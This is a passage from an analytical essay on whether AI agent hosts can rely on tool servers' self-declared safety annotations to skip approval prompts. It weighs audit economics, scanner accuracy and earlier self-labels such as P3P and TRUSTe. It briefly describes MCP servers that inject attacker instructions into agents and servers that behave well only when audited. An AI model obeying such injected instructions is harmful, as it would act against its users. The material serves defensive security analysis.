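Townsend also shows that random checks can be better than certain ones. When a check is certain, a liar gains nothing and loses a good deal. The parties can therefore check less often, saving the cost of each skipped check, as long as lying still leaves the liar worse off. If the penalty is large enough, the chance of a check can be close to zero. With a penalty of 10,000 dollars for the 10-dollar lie, the directory would need to audit only one safe claim in 800. But a penalty that large would also scare honest authors out of making claims.

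Sometimes tools compete for a limited number of exemptions, as when a host exempts only one tool per server. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) analyses how to give a prize to one of several candidates who all want it, when the giver can check their claims at a cost but can't charge or fine them. Under the best rule, the giver picks a favourite and sets a threshold in advance. If no other candidate's claimed value, minus the cost of checking it, exceeds the threshold, the favourite wins without any check. Otherwise the giver checks the candidate with the highest claimed value after subtracting that cost, and that candidate wins if the claim is true.

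Suppose a host wants to exempt the safer of two tools, A and B. Each tool's safety is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and each check is as bad for the host as a 0.02 drop in the exempted tool's safety. The formula gives a cut-off t with t²/2 = 0.02, so t is 0.2. If A is the favourite and B's claimed safety is below 0.2, the host exempts A without checking it. If B's claimed safety is higher than that, the host checks whichever tool has the higher claimed safety. If a check is instead as bad as a 0.125 drop in safety, the cut-off rises to 0.5, so the host relies on the favourite more often.

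A tool makes a better favourite if its expected safety is higher, if its safety is less uncertain, or if it takes more effort to check. The payroll company's server fits this description better than the anonymous converter does. The result assumes that checks are perfect and that the host follows its own rule. The second assumption is harder to meet than it looks, because when the rule works, every check confirms a true claim, so the host has little reason to keep checking.

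### If the auditor can stop auditing

An auditor who never finds anything will be tempted to stop auditing to save money. Game theorists study this problem using inspection games, where an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the field and gives a central place to "leadership", in which the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it. *Recursive inspection games* (Von Stengel, 2016) shows that if the inspector commits to a random schedule, the other party acts legally as long as inspections remain. Without that commitment, the other party sometimes breaks the rule, even though the inspector uses the same schedule.

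The condition "as long as inspections remain" fails once a directory has spent its monthly audit budget. An operator who knows the budget is spent can lie safely until the next month, so the directory should either keep the number of remaining audits secret or decide at random, independently for each claim, whether to audit it.

A directory could commit to its audit rate by paying an outside auditor for a fixed number of audits, whatever the results. It could also publish the hash of a random seed before drawing the claims to audit, and the seed itself afterwards. Anyone could then confirm that it had audited the claims that were drawn.

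Now suppose that nothing binds the auditor. An audit costs 2, or twice as much as a prompt, and protects one call. If the claim is false, the audit exposes it with probability 0.8 and prevents a loss of 200. If p is the share of safe claims that are false, auditing is worth the money only if

p × 0.8 × 200 > 2

or p > 1.25%. When fewer claims are false, the auditor stops and lying becomes free. When more are false, the auditor checks every claim and lying no longer pays. The two sides settle where 1.25% of safe claims are false and the auditor checks 11.4% of them at random.

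The penalty doesn't appear in this formula. A larger penalty lets the auditor check fewer claims, but it doesn't change how many claims are false. To reduce lying, the auditor needs audits that are better or use fewer resources.

This derivation leaves out the host's option to prompt. When 1.25% of safe claims are false, the expected loss is 2.5 from letting a call run, at least 2 from auditing first, and only 1 from prompting. The host therefore always prompts and never audits. Operators of harmful tools then risk nothing by making a false claim, so they may as well make it, and the flag gives the host no information.

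The result changes if one audit covers n calls to the same tool. The auditor is then willing to check once p reaches 1.25% / n. At that point, letting the calls run leads to an average loss of 2.5 / n per call.

| Calls covered by one audit | Safe claims that are false | Average cost per call | Cheaper than a prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25% | 2.50 | no |
| 2 | 0.63% | 1.25 | no |
| 3 | 0.42% | 0.83 | yes |
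| 10 | 0.13% | 0.25 | yes |
| 100 | 0.013% | 0.03 | yes |

The first two rows show where the sides would settle if the host couldn't prompt. At three or more calls, the false share is below the 0.5% threshold, so the host can skip the prompt even though some operators still lie. In general, the number of calls an audit covers has to exceed its cost, measured in prompts, divided by s. A thorough audit that costs $50, the price of 500 prompts, would have to cover more than 625 calls.

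A directory can spread the cost of an audit over every host that uses the tool, but it may care less than users do about their losses. If it bears only a tenth of those losses, it tolerates ten times as many false claims, and an audit that covers ten calls leaves the share of false claims at 1.25% again. Another stable outcome is always possible, in which hosts prompt for everything, nobody audits, and claims that a tool is safe stay worthless. A binding audit rate prevents this because the auditor has to keep checking even when checks seem pointless.

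### How many alarms are false

An audit can also wrongly flag an honest claim. For *Rethinking MCP Security*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) collected 64,611 distinct MCP servers and got more than 37,288 of them ready for live testing. Existing security scanners flagged 96.89% of the servers as risky. When the researchers checked a sample of the alerts by hand, fewer than half were real, and the scanners often gave conflicting results. Even if every harmful tool were among the 96.89%, an alert would raise the chance of harm in the running example only from 10% to 10.3%.

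When there is little to find, most of a scanner's alarms can be false even if the scanner isn't especially bad. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) tested three scanners that a public registry runs on agent skills, files that tell an agent how to use its tools. Two reviewers judged 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts, then settled their disagreements. The published rates imply that about 39% of the skills in the pool deserved a flag.

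False safe claims should be much rarer than that. Suppose penalties have deterred most liars in the running example, but 8 of the 100 harmful tools still make a safe claim. Five do so by mistake and three because their operators are thieves. All 900 harmless tools also make a safe claim. The table applies each scanner's error rates to these 908 claims.

| Scanner | False claims flagged (of 8) | True claims flagged (of 900) | Correct alarms in the test | Correct alarms here | Chance of harm without an alarm |
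|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 4.9 | 168 | 67% | 2.8% | 0.42% |
| Static analysis | 1.7 | 42 | 75% | 4.0% | 0.72% |
| VirusTotal | 2.0 | 139 | 51% | 1.4% | 0.78% |

The language model's scanner is slightly useful to a host, even though nearly all its alarms are false. The 735 tools it passes are just below the 0.5% threshold, so the host can prompt only for the 173 that the scanner flags. This reduces the host's overall loss by about 12% compared with prompting for every tool.

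A directory would do far more harm if it removed a tool after every alarm. If it ran this scanner on a random 11.4% of the claims, it would remove, on average, 19 harmless tools and about 0.5 harmful ones. Until a person confirms the problem, a tool that triggers an alarm should therefore lose only its exemption from prompts.

The figures are only a rough guide, because Xiong and Zhang's reviewers flagged anything that warranted human review, not only false claims of safety, and because a scanner may do better or worse on tools than on skills. A clean result also deserves some doubt, since the reviewers judged that about 24% of the skills no scanner flagged should have been flagged.

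A scanner's accuracy depends heavily on the kind of fault. Kraishan checked 294 of a scanner's findings by hand and found 56% of them correct. That figure was 93% for software dependencies without a fixed version, which show up in a single line of a file, but only 17% for command injection, where an attacker's text runs as a command, because that depends on what the program does with the text later. The scanner's overall precision would therefore mislead anyone who cares about one kind of fault.

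### What each kind of audit can observe

The simplest audits read only what the server declares, and they are poor at catching a server that lies. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a test of Cisco's MCP scanner on 1,907 sessions, including some in which a tampered server attacked the agent. The scanner flagged 15.9% of the attacks and 16.3% of the harmless sessions, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. It missed reworded instructions and any change made only in the code. Another scanner, mcp-scan, detected 4 of the 120 malicious servers that researchers built for *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025).

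Honest descriptions can still reveal a tool's weaknesses. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis*, had language models read only the published descriptions of 177 tools and look for tools that could pass an attacker's instructions to the agent. The system found 94 of the 95 tools that live tests confirmed as vulnerable. It cost $1.65 per server, or about 19 cents per tool, which is close to the audit cost of 2 prompts in the running example. But the method assumes that the descriptions are truthful, so it can't check a claim that a tool is safe. An audit that can check such a claim will probably cost more.

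The remaining methods look at the tool itself.

| Method | What it can observe | What it can miss | Main practical limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the code | Rare branches, hidden conditions, every file or network operation in the program | Whether the operator runs this code, and what outside services do with the data | Some servers publish no code |
| Running the tool in a test environment | What particular calls changed or sent out | Calls that the tester didn't try, and behavior reserved for real customers | Many servers don't start, or need an account |
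| Logging real calls | What the current version did with real inputs | Anything that happens inside a remote server | Harm may already have happened, and logs contain private data |

Zhang and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 18,770 servers in the official registry offer only a remote address, so auditors have no package or source code to read. Test environments also miss many servers. Afsar sampled from the local packages, which make up 30.7% of the registry, and fewer than half of them started on the first attempt, so a simple test program can reach about 15% of all servers. Chen and colleagues reached more by having AI agents repair the servers that failed.

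The number of test calls needed depends on how often the tool misbehaves. If a "read-only" tool changes something on one call in 20, a tester needs 32 randomly chosen calls for an 80% chance of seeing it. At one call in 1,000, the tester needs about 1,600. Reading the code first can shorten the search, because a suspicious branch shows which inputs to try. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) combines the two methods. It looks in the code for paths by which an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, then tries to trigger them in the running server. It raised no false alarms on a set of benign servers, though its test calls missed some real faults.

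Logs are more useful when the host can observe what the server does during a call. For a local server, the operating system can record which files the program opened and which machines it contacted. For a remote one, the host sees only the request and the reply. It can sometimes check the effect independently, for instance by reading a customer's record directly from the database before and after a call that was supposed to change nothing. But this check won't show whether the server copied the record elsewhere.

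### Changes after the audit

The operator of a remote server can replace the code the day after an audit. Two studies of the official registry measure how fast the published information changes, but neither examines what the tools do.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, reconstructed 120 snapshots of the registry over 89 days. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed in some way, and 3.3% changed their description. Three-quarters of servers never changed, and the busiest 5% produced 61% of all changes. Multiplying the average daily rate by 30 would have given 36%, about three times the actual share, because the same servers keep changing.

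Kraishan found less stability because the data cover only the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Of these, 40.6% had changed a description, an address or some other detail without changing the identifiers that a user would recognise, and 370 (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but an installed client gets no notice of them, and the registry can't distinguish a move from a takeover. The registry also keeps no record of tool definitions, so it wouldn't show a change to `readOnlyHint`.

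Bharti found that re-auditing the servers that have changed most in the past misses most of the servers whose descriptions later change, even though changes are concentrated. Re-checking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, and about 10% of all such servers, since around half were new arrivals with no history. Past changes did predict future ones, but only 5% of servers had ever changed their description, so the ranking could not distinguish among the rest.

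Bharti recommends storing a hash of the text with each verdict, re-checking when the hash changes, and regularly sweeping the whole registry. Changed descriptions would trigger about 39 re-checks a day. A monthly sweep would add about 630 a day, and a weekly one about 2,700. In Bharti's own scanner, 747 of the 18,543 live verdicts were out of date because they applied to descriptions that servers no longer published. About half of those had been out of date from the start because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry.

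These descriptions are blurbs of at most 100 characters, separate from the tool descriptions and annotations that a host receives. A host or directory can apply the same method to annotations by hashing each server's tool list, but the hash will not change if the operator changes only the code. Some servers also vanish before anyone can re-check them. Afsar reports that 41.6% of the servers confirmed in *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security audit of 414 internet-facing servers, disappeared within three days between measurement runs.

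A dishonest server may also behave well only during tests. Suppose the server recognises three audits in four, perhaps because they come from the directory's own network or use accounts with no history. Then s falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and the directory has to audit 45% of safe claims instead of 11.4%. If the server recognises nine in ten, s is 0.08, and the directory detects too few lies even if it audits every claim.

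Unannounced checks on live behavior deal with both problems. The auditor calls the tool at random times through ordinary hosts, using accounts that look like any customer's but contain only planted records. A server that can't tell which calls are checks risks being caught each time it misbehaves. The checks also test the code currently running. They can't expose a server that steals only from a particular victim, and they need permission from the hosts and services involved.

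### Whether to skip the prompt

In the running example, 908 tools make a safe claim and 8 of those claims are false. Suppose audits expose 80% of the mistakes but only 20% of the thieves, who try to recognise the auditor, and that unannounced checks raise the share of thieves exposed to 80%. The table shows the average loss from letting one call run, which the host should compare with the loss from a prompt, 1. It assumes that the host stops trusting every tool an audit exposes and that no harmless tool fails an audit. The last column uses the earlier assumption that an unapproved call to a thief's tool causes a loss of 2,000.

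| Audit policy | False claims left | Chance of harm | Average loss if all harm costs 200 | Average loss if thieves cost 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 11.4% of claims | 7.5 | 0.82% | 1.65 | 7.5 |
| Every claim | 3.4 | 0.38% | 0.75 | 5.5 |
| Every claim, with unannounced checks | 1.6 | 0.18% | 0.35 | 1.6 |

The host should keep prompting if it relies on random audits alone. These audits deter operators who weigh the penalty against the gain, but they remove few of the mistakes and hardly any thieves. The host can skip the prompt if every claim that a tool is safe must pass an audit before the tool is exempted, and if a thief could do no more damage than an accident. A sandbox or a login with limited permissions can limit the damage to that level. For a tool with access to payroll or private mail, the host should prompt even after the best audits in the table.

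The audits also have to save more than they cost. With unannounced checks, skipping the prompt saves about 0.65 per call, so an audit that costs 2 recovers its cost after four calls and one that costs 500 after about 780. A small tool that only one host uses may never get enough calls, and the host should keep prompting for it.

An exemption also needs an expiry date, because a tool can turn harmful while its label stays the same. Nobody has measured how often this happens. If it happened to one exempt tool in 1,000 each month, the chance of harm would pass 0.5% after about five weeks under the second policy in the table, and after a little over three months under the last. The host should resume prompting at that point unless somebody has audited the tool again. If the server's tool list or address changes, the host should resume prompting immediately.

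## What happened to earlier self-declared labels

Most of the gains, penalties and detection rates in the running example are assumptions, because few hosts have acted on tool annotations long enough to show how operators respond. But websites and apps have carried self-declared labels for more than twenty years, and researchers have checked many of them for accuracy.

### P3P and the browser that took sites at their word

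The World Wide Web Consortium published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 2002, which let a website describe its privacy practices in a form that software could read. The full version was a long file. The short version, called a *compact policy*, was a string of codes that a site sent with a cookie (a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser). The code NAV meant that the site recorded which pages a visitor viewed, and TEL meant that it might use the data for telemarketing.

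Internet Explorer versions 6 to 8 acted on these strings without asking the user. *Token Attempt* (Leon, Cranor and colleagues, 2010) describes the default setting, which few people changed. It blocked a third-party cookie, such as an advertiser's, if the cookie came with no compact policy, or with one that said the company used personal data without offering a choice. Companies therefore had a reason to send a favourable string, which kept their cookies working. A host that prompts the user for every tool except those declared safe gives operators the same incentive.

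The browser checked only for combinations of codes that it was set to reject. It ignored codes it didn't recognize and never checked that the required ones were present. Amazon sent the single code AMZN, which isn't in the standard, and its cookies got through. Facebook's entire compact policy in 2009 was the word HONK.

Leon and colleagues collected compact policies from 33,139 websites in August 2010 and checked them for invalid codes, missing codes and contradictions, such as a site that claimed to hold no identifying data but planned to telephone its visitors. They found at least one such error on 34% of the sites. The sites weren't a random sample. Some companies repeated the same faulty policy across hundreds of addresses, and grouping the results by domain lowers the rate to 24%. The method could not detect a false policy if its codes were valid and consistent, so the share of sites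 with inaccurate policies may be higher than 34%.

Copying explains many of the errors. Microsoft's own support site recommended the string "CAO PSA OUR" as a way around a cookie problem, although it lacks two required kinds of code. Leon and colleagues found it in 2,756 policies, a quarter of all the faulty ones. A post on the O'Reilly blog offered another string that would let a cookie "survive any privacy setting", and 4,360 sites used it. That string contains no formal error, so the 34% error rate excludes these sites. When the researchers checked 30 of them, 15 had no readable privacy policy, and none of the other 15 had a policy that properly matched the codes. Counting the string as false on all 4,360 sites would raise the error rate to 47%.

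Some of the people who pasted these strings may not have thought of them as statements, only as a fix they had found online for a broken page. One question-and-answer site published an example with a warning that the codes must be true of the reader's own site, and the researchers found no copies of that example.

Because of the reward, the label carried almost no information. Only 381 of the 33,139 policies, or 1.1%, would have led the browser to restrict a cookie. Suppose a tenth of these sites had practices the filter was meant to stop. Even if all 381 policies belonged to that tenth, 88.5% of the tenth still passed, so the false-safe ratio, r, was at least 0.885. In the running example, a claim that weak would lower the chance of harm from 10% to 9%.

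Bad policies were easy to detect, since anyone could read HONK, but they carried no penalty. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was a statement on which consumers could rely. In January of that year, somebody proposed a string that would pass the filter, plus an extra code meaning roughly "just kidding". Cranor (2002) replied on a public mailing list that this broke the specification, and that many people thought the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would see it as deceptive. By 2010, according to Leon and colleagues, the FTC had taken no action over a machine-readable policy. Private lawyers later made some use of Leon and colleagues' study, which Justia's *In Re Facebook Internet Tracking Litigation* (2015) lists among the exhibits in a suit over Facebook's tracking.

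Leon and colleagues expected fewer errors if the browser rejected malformed strings, but warned that harder-to-detect errors might replace them. The O'Reilly string shows how easily that could happen. OpenAI and Anthropic require every listed tool to carry certain hints, which is also a check on form. It stops an operator from leaving a field blank but not from copying a reassuring set of values.

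### Privacy labels in app stores

Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020, and Google's equivalent, the Data Safety section, came into effect in July 2022. For both, the developer fills in a form stating which kinds of data the app collects and why. The labels are read by people choosing an app. A false label might win some downloads, but it doesn't disable a safeguard, so the developer has less to gain from one than a website did under P3P.

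Even so, the labels are often wrong. *Lalaine* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2022) ran iPhone apps and checked their labels against the data they sent. *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024) did something similar for Android, as did *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026) for Apple's Vision Pro headset. Other studies, including one by Mozilla (2023) and *Disclosure Divergence* (Khatun and Bello, 2026), compared labels with the same developers' privacy policies.

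| Study | Apps | What the researchers compared the label with | Apps with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | 5,102 on iOS | Data the app sent | 67% |
| Mozilla | 40 on Android | Privacy policy | nearly 80% |
| Arkalakis and colleagues | almost 5,000 on Android | Data the app read or sent | 81% |
| Khatun and Bello | 6,051 on Android, collected in August and September 2025 | Privacy policy | over 90% |
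| Xiong and colleagues | 324 on Vision Pro | Data the app sent | 58%, including faults in policies and manifests |

All of these percentages are imperfect estimates of how often labels are wrong. Xiao and colleagues chose apps that used sensitive functions or whose labels disagreed with their policies, so 67% is too high for iPhone apps in general. Arkalakis and colleagues counted data as collected once an app read it, but Google asks developers to declare only data that leaves the device, and it exempts some transfers, such as those to a company that processes data on the developer's behalf. Some of the 81% may therefore have followed Google's rules. The Vision Pro figure is too low, because 20 minutes of automated testing will miss some of what an app does, and 77 of the apps sent nothing in that time.

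Comparisons with privacy policies have a different weakness. A Google spokesperson told The Record that Mozilla had confused company-wide policies with declarations about a single app. The objection is partly valid, since a company's policy may also cover its website and shops, and it applies to Khatun and Bello's figure as well. Khatun and Bello also used a language model to read the policies. At its measured accuracy, the model would misread about one category per app if a typical policy mentioned six, so many apps with perfect labels would show a mismatch. Their finding that labels and policies disagree on about a third of individual disclosures is more informative, because misreadings could explain only a small part of that disagreement.

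Developers also have more reason to list data in a privacy policy than on a label, because leaving it out of the policy can bring legal trouble, while leaving it off the label makes the app look better. This may explain why policies listed more kinds of data than labels did in a comparison of 2,047 apps on the Spanish market (*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits*, 2026). The gap is widest for the most reassuring label, "Data Not Collected". *SoK* (2026), a review of research on privacy documents, cites a study of 474,669 iPhone apps in which 97% of those with this label had policies that indicated collection.

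#### Why honest developers get labels wrong

Much of the data leaves through code that the developer didn't write. Apps often include ready-made components for advertising, analytics or payments, and the developer is responsible for what these collect. Xiao and colleagues examined 18 guides from component suppliers on how to fill in Apple's label and found that 14 were incomplete, wrong or vague. One analytics component collected precise location from 76 apps, but its supplier's guide did not tell developers to declare location, so a developer who followed it carefully would have published a false label.

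Arkalakis and colleagues traced 41% of the discrepancies to the app's own code, where developers don't have that excuse. Khandelwal, Nayak and colleagues found both over-reporting and under-reporting across 1.1 million Android apps. A developer who wanted only to look good would not over-report, so confusion or caution must explain some of the errors.

Unclear definitions also contribute to inaccurate labels. *PrivPRISM* (2026) cites a comparison of more than 100,000 apps sold in both Apple's and Google's stores, which found that 60% declared different practices to the two companies. Tool authors face a smaller version of this problem because OpenAI and Anthropic define a destructive tool differently.

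In the running example, honest developers of harmful tools must label them correctly more than 95% of the time before a host can skip the prompt. App developers seem to fall far short of that, even though they have little reason to lie. The comparison is a little unfair to tool authors, because Apple's form covers 32 kinds of data and up to six purposes for each, which leaves far more room for mistakes than four hints do. But tool authors, like app developers, depend on other people's libraries and may not know what those libraries send out.

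#### Have the labels improved?

There is little sign that the labels have become more accurate. Recent studies still find mismatches in more than half of the apps they test, but no two studies use both the same apps and the same measure, so they can't establish a trend. Arkalakis and colleagues followed apps over time and found that problems persisted for a year after Google made the Data safety section mandatory.

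Apple has a second label that is closer to a tool annotation. Since May 2024, it has required a *privacy manifest*, a file inside the app that Apple's software can read during review. One true-or-false field records whether the app tracks its users. Xiong and colleagues found manifests in 84 of their 324 apps. In 23 of these, the field was set to false although the app sent data to known tracking domains. In another 7, it was correctly set to true. If no other app in the group tracked its users, 23 of the 30 tracking apps were labeled as not tracking, which makes r at least 0.77. The numbers are small, and a developer might argue that some of those domains, which belong to analytics firms, don't count as tracking. Still, a true-or-false field that software reads has not been more reliable than a label written for people.

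Xiao and colleagues reported in 2022 that Apple did not verify its labels. Xiong and colleagues sent Apple their findings, and Apple reproduced them, but the researchers do not mention Apple removing or penalising any app. They found contact details for 119 of the 188 developers concerned, emailed them and received 10 replies. Two developers agreed to correct or refine their disclosures. Others cited their suppliers' documentation, or argued that a broad heading such as "Diagnostics" already covered the data.

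### TRUSTe and the sites that wanted its seal

Even a seal from an outside body can rest largely on self-assessment. From 1997, a California organisation called TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal to show their visitors. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports that sites paid up to $7,999 a year and largely assessed their own practices. They hoped the seal would bring more registrations and sales, and one customer reported a rise in registrations.

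Edelman tested the TRUSTe seal against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor visited websites automatically, gave each form a fresh email address to see how much junk mail followed, and scanned downloads for spyware. The data covered about half a million popular sites in early 2006, including 924 with the seal. Of the certified sites, 5.4% failed SiteAdvisor's tests, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

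The seal appeared on 50 of the 13,198 bad sites and 874 of the 516,183 good ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a false-safe ratio, r, of 2.2. In the running example, a claim with that ratio would raise the chance of harm from 10% to 20%, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site less for having the seal.

Mittal's second theorem suggests why. A credential separates good providers from bad ones only if it costs the bad ones more. TRUSTe's fee did not depend on whether a site was honest, and a site that bundled spyware could fill in a self-assessment as easily as any other. Dubious sites may also have needed the reassurance more. Famous firms had joined first and given the seal its reputation, and others then made use of it. Among the 61 sites certified in July 1998, none failed the tests, but among the 1,554 certified in January 2006, 3.4% did. (Edelman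 had only 2006 ratings, so the earlier figure assumes that sites hadn't changed.)

The risk of losing the seal was small. Edelman reports two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. TRUSTe said that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

In reply to an earlier version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) stated that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. It also stated that, of four bad sites Edelman had named, two had left the programme and one had never been certified but had appeared on the public list because of a database error. Such errors could not easily explain the study's result, because 28 of the 50 bad sites would have to have been listed by mistake for the seal to be merely uninformative.

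TRUSTe's better argument was that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. TRUSTe certified that a site followed its published privacy policy, and a site could disclose that it shared email addresses, send its users large amounts of junk mail and still comply. The seal could therefore be accurate even if the site left visitors worse off. A host has the same problem when a tool is truthfully flagged as read-only but passes private mail to a stranger.

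A stricter rival, BBBOnLine's privacy seal, did better. It required membership of a local Better Business Bureau and a more detailed review. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the data were bad, which gives an r of about 0.4. The evidence is thin, because with 7 bad sites the seal would have carried no information. The review was also slow. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates when Edelman checked, and it later closed the programme to new applicants.

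Sites with a TRUSTe seal were also no more likely than others to have a correct machine-readable label. Leon and colleagues found 391 TRUSTe members with compact policies, and 34% of those policies contained errors, the same share as among all the sites they collected.

#### The action against the certifier

The FTC eventually acted against TRUSTe itself. Its complaint, *In the Matter of True Ultimate Standards Everywhere, Inc* (2015), alleges that TRUSTe promised to recertify every member annually but skipped the review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe also let members keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. The company settled in November 2014 without admitting wrongdoing, and the FTC announced the final order the following March (FTC, 2015).

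TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. A proper website review could easily cost more than that in staff time, so skipping reviews could still have been profitable after the payment. The Center for Digital Democracy and other consumer groups asked for stronger sanctions. The order did allow the FTC to seek up to $16,000 for each future violation, so misrepresenting another 1,000 reviews could cost up to $16 million.

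New York's attorney general brought another case against TRUSTe in 2017. According to the law firm Hunton, the state alleged that TRUSTe had failed to scan most or all of the children's pages on 32 customers' websites for tracking technology, and had certified sites despite signs of unlawful tracking. TRUSTe paid $100,000 and agreed to strengthen its assessments. In both cases, the regulator penalised the auditor for audits it hadn't properly done. Such penalties are useful where a directory promises reviews, but they don't punish the operator who made the false claim.

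### When the seller can't choose the grade

Restaurants in Los Angeles County have displayed hygiene grades in their windows since 1998. County inspectors set the grades, rather than the restaurants themselves. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found that after the grades were introduced, inspection scores rose, diners began to respond to differences in hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

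Later research casts doubt on the last result. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), used more hospital data and added records of illnesses that doctors must report. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards whatever the county did. Using the same method, they found a similar drop in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. This doesn't refute the finding that diners paid attention to the grades, but it does mean that better inspection scores need not lead to fewer sick customers. Similarly, if a directory audits tools, more of them could pass its tests without doing any less damage.

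Before US law made nutrition labels compulsory in the mid-1990s, salad dressing manufacturers could leave the fat content off the bottle but could not legally misstate it, and printing it cost very little. These conditions are close to the ones that unraveling requires. In *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000), Alan Mathios used supermarket sales data to test whether unraveling occurred. All the low-fat dressings had labels, but most of the fattier ones had none. Unraveling was therefore only partial, and buyers could not tell from a missing label whether a dressing was fairly fatty or very fatty.

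When labels became compulsory, the fattiest dressings lost market share. Buyers would have had no reason to switch if they had already assumed the worst about unlabelled bottles. Like the receivers in the laboratory, they had not been suspicious enough of missing labels, even on a product they could buy every week.

### How closely these labels resemble tool annotations

| Label | Did the labelled party want an accurate label? | Penalty for a false one | Audit | Accuracy | Resemblance to tool annotations |
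|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3P compact policies | Often not, since the truth could cost a site its cookies | No FTC action by 2010 | None, and the browser accepted nonsense | Errors on at least 34% of sites studied | Very close where hosts skip prompts for a flag |
| App-store privacy labels | Mixed, with a modest gain from looking good | Little beyond requests to correct | Mostly outside researchers | Mismatches in 58% to over 90% of apps, by differing measures | Close on honest error, less so on incentives |
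| TRUSTe seal | Dubious sites did not | Two revocations in ten years | Partly self-assessment, with over 1,000 missed reviews | Certified sites failed tests twice as often as others | Close to a directory badge that involves little testing |
| Los Angeles hygiene grades | Dirty restaurants did not, but they couldn't set the grade | A lower grade | Inspection by the county | Grades informed diners, but the effect on illness is doubtful | Close to an independent test report, not to a flag |
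| Fat content on salad dressing | Makers of fatty dressings preferred silence | Legal liability for misstatement | Food regulators | Low-fat products disclosed, and most others did not | Useful for missing annotations, if false ones were impossible |

P3P is the most worrying precedent because software acted on the label and users rarely saw the result. A person whose browser accepted an advertiser's cookie noticed nothing, whereas a customer whose records disappear after a "read-only" tool call has a reason to complain and some chance of finding the cause. Operators whose tools accidentally destroy data therefore face a greater risk of penalties for a false label than websites did, while operators that secretly copy data face about as little risk as websites did.
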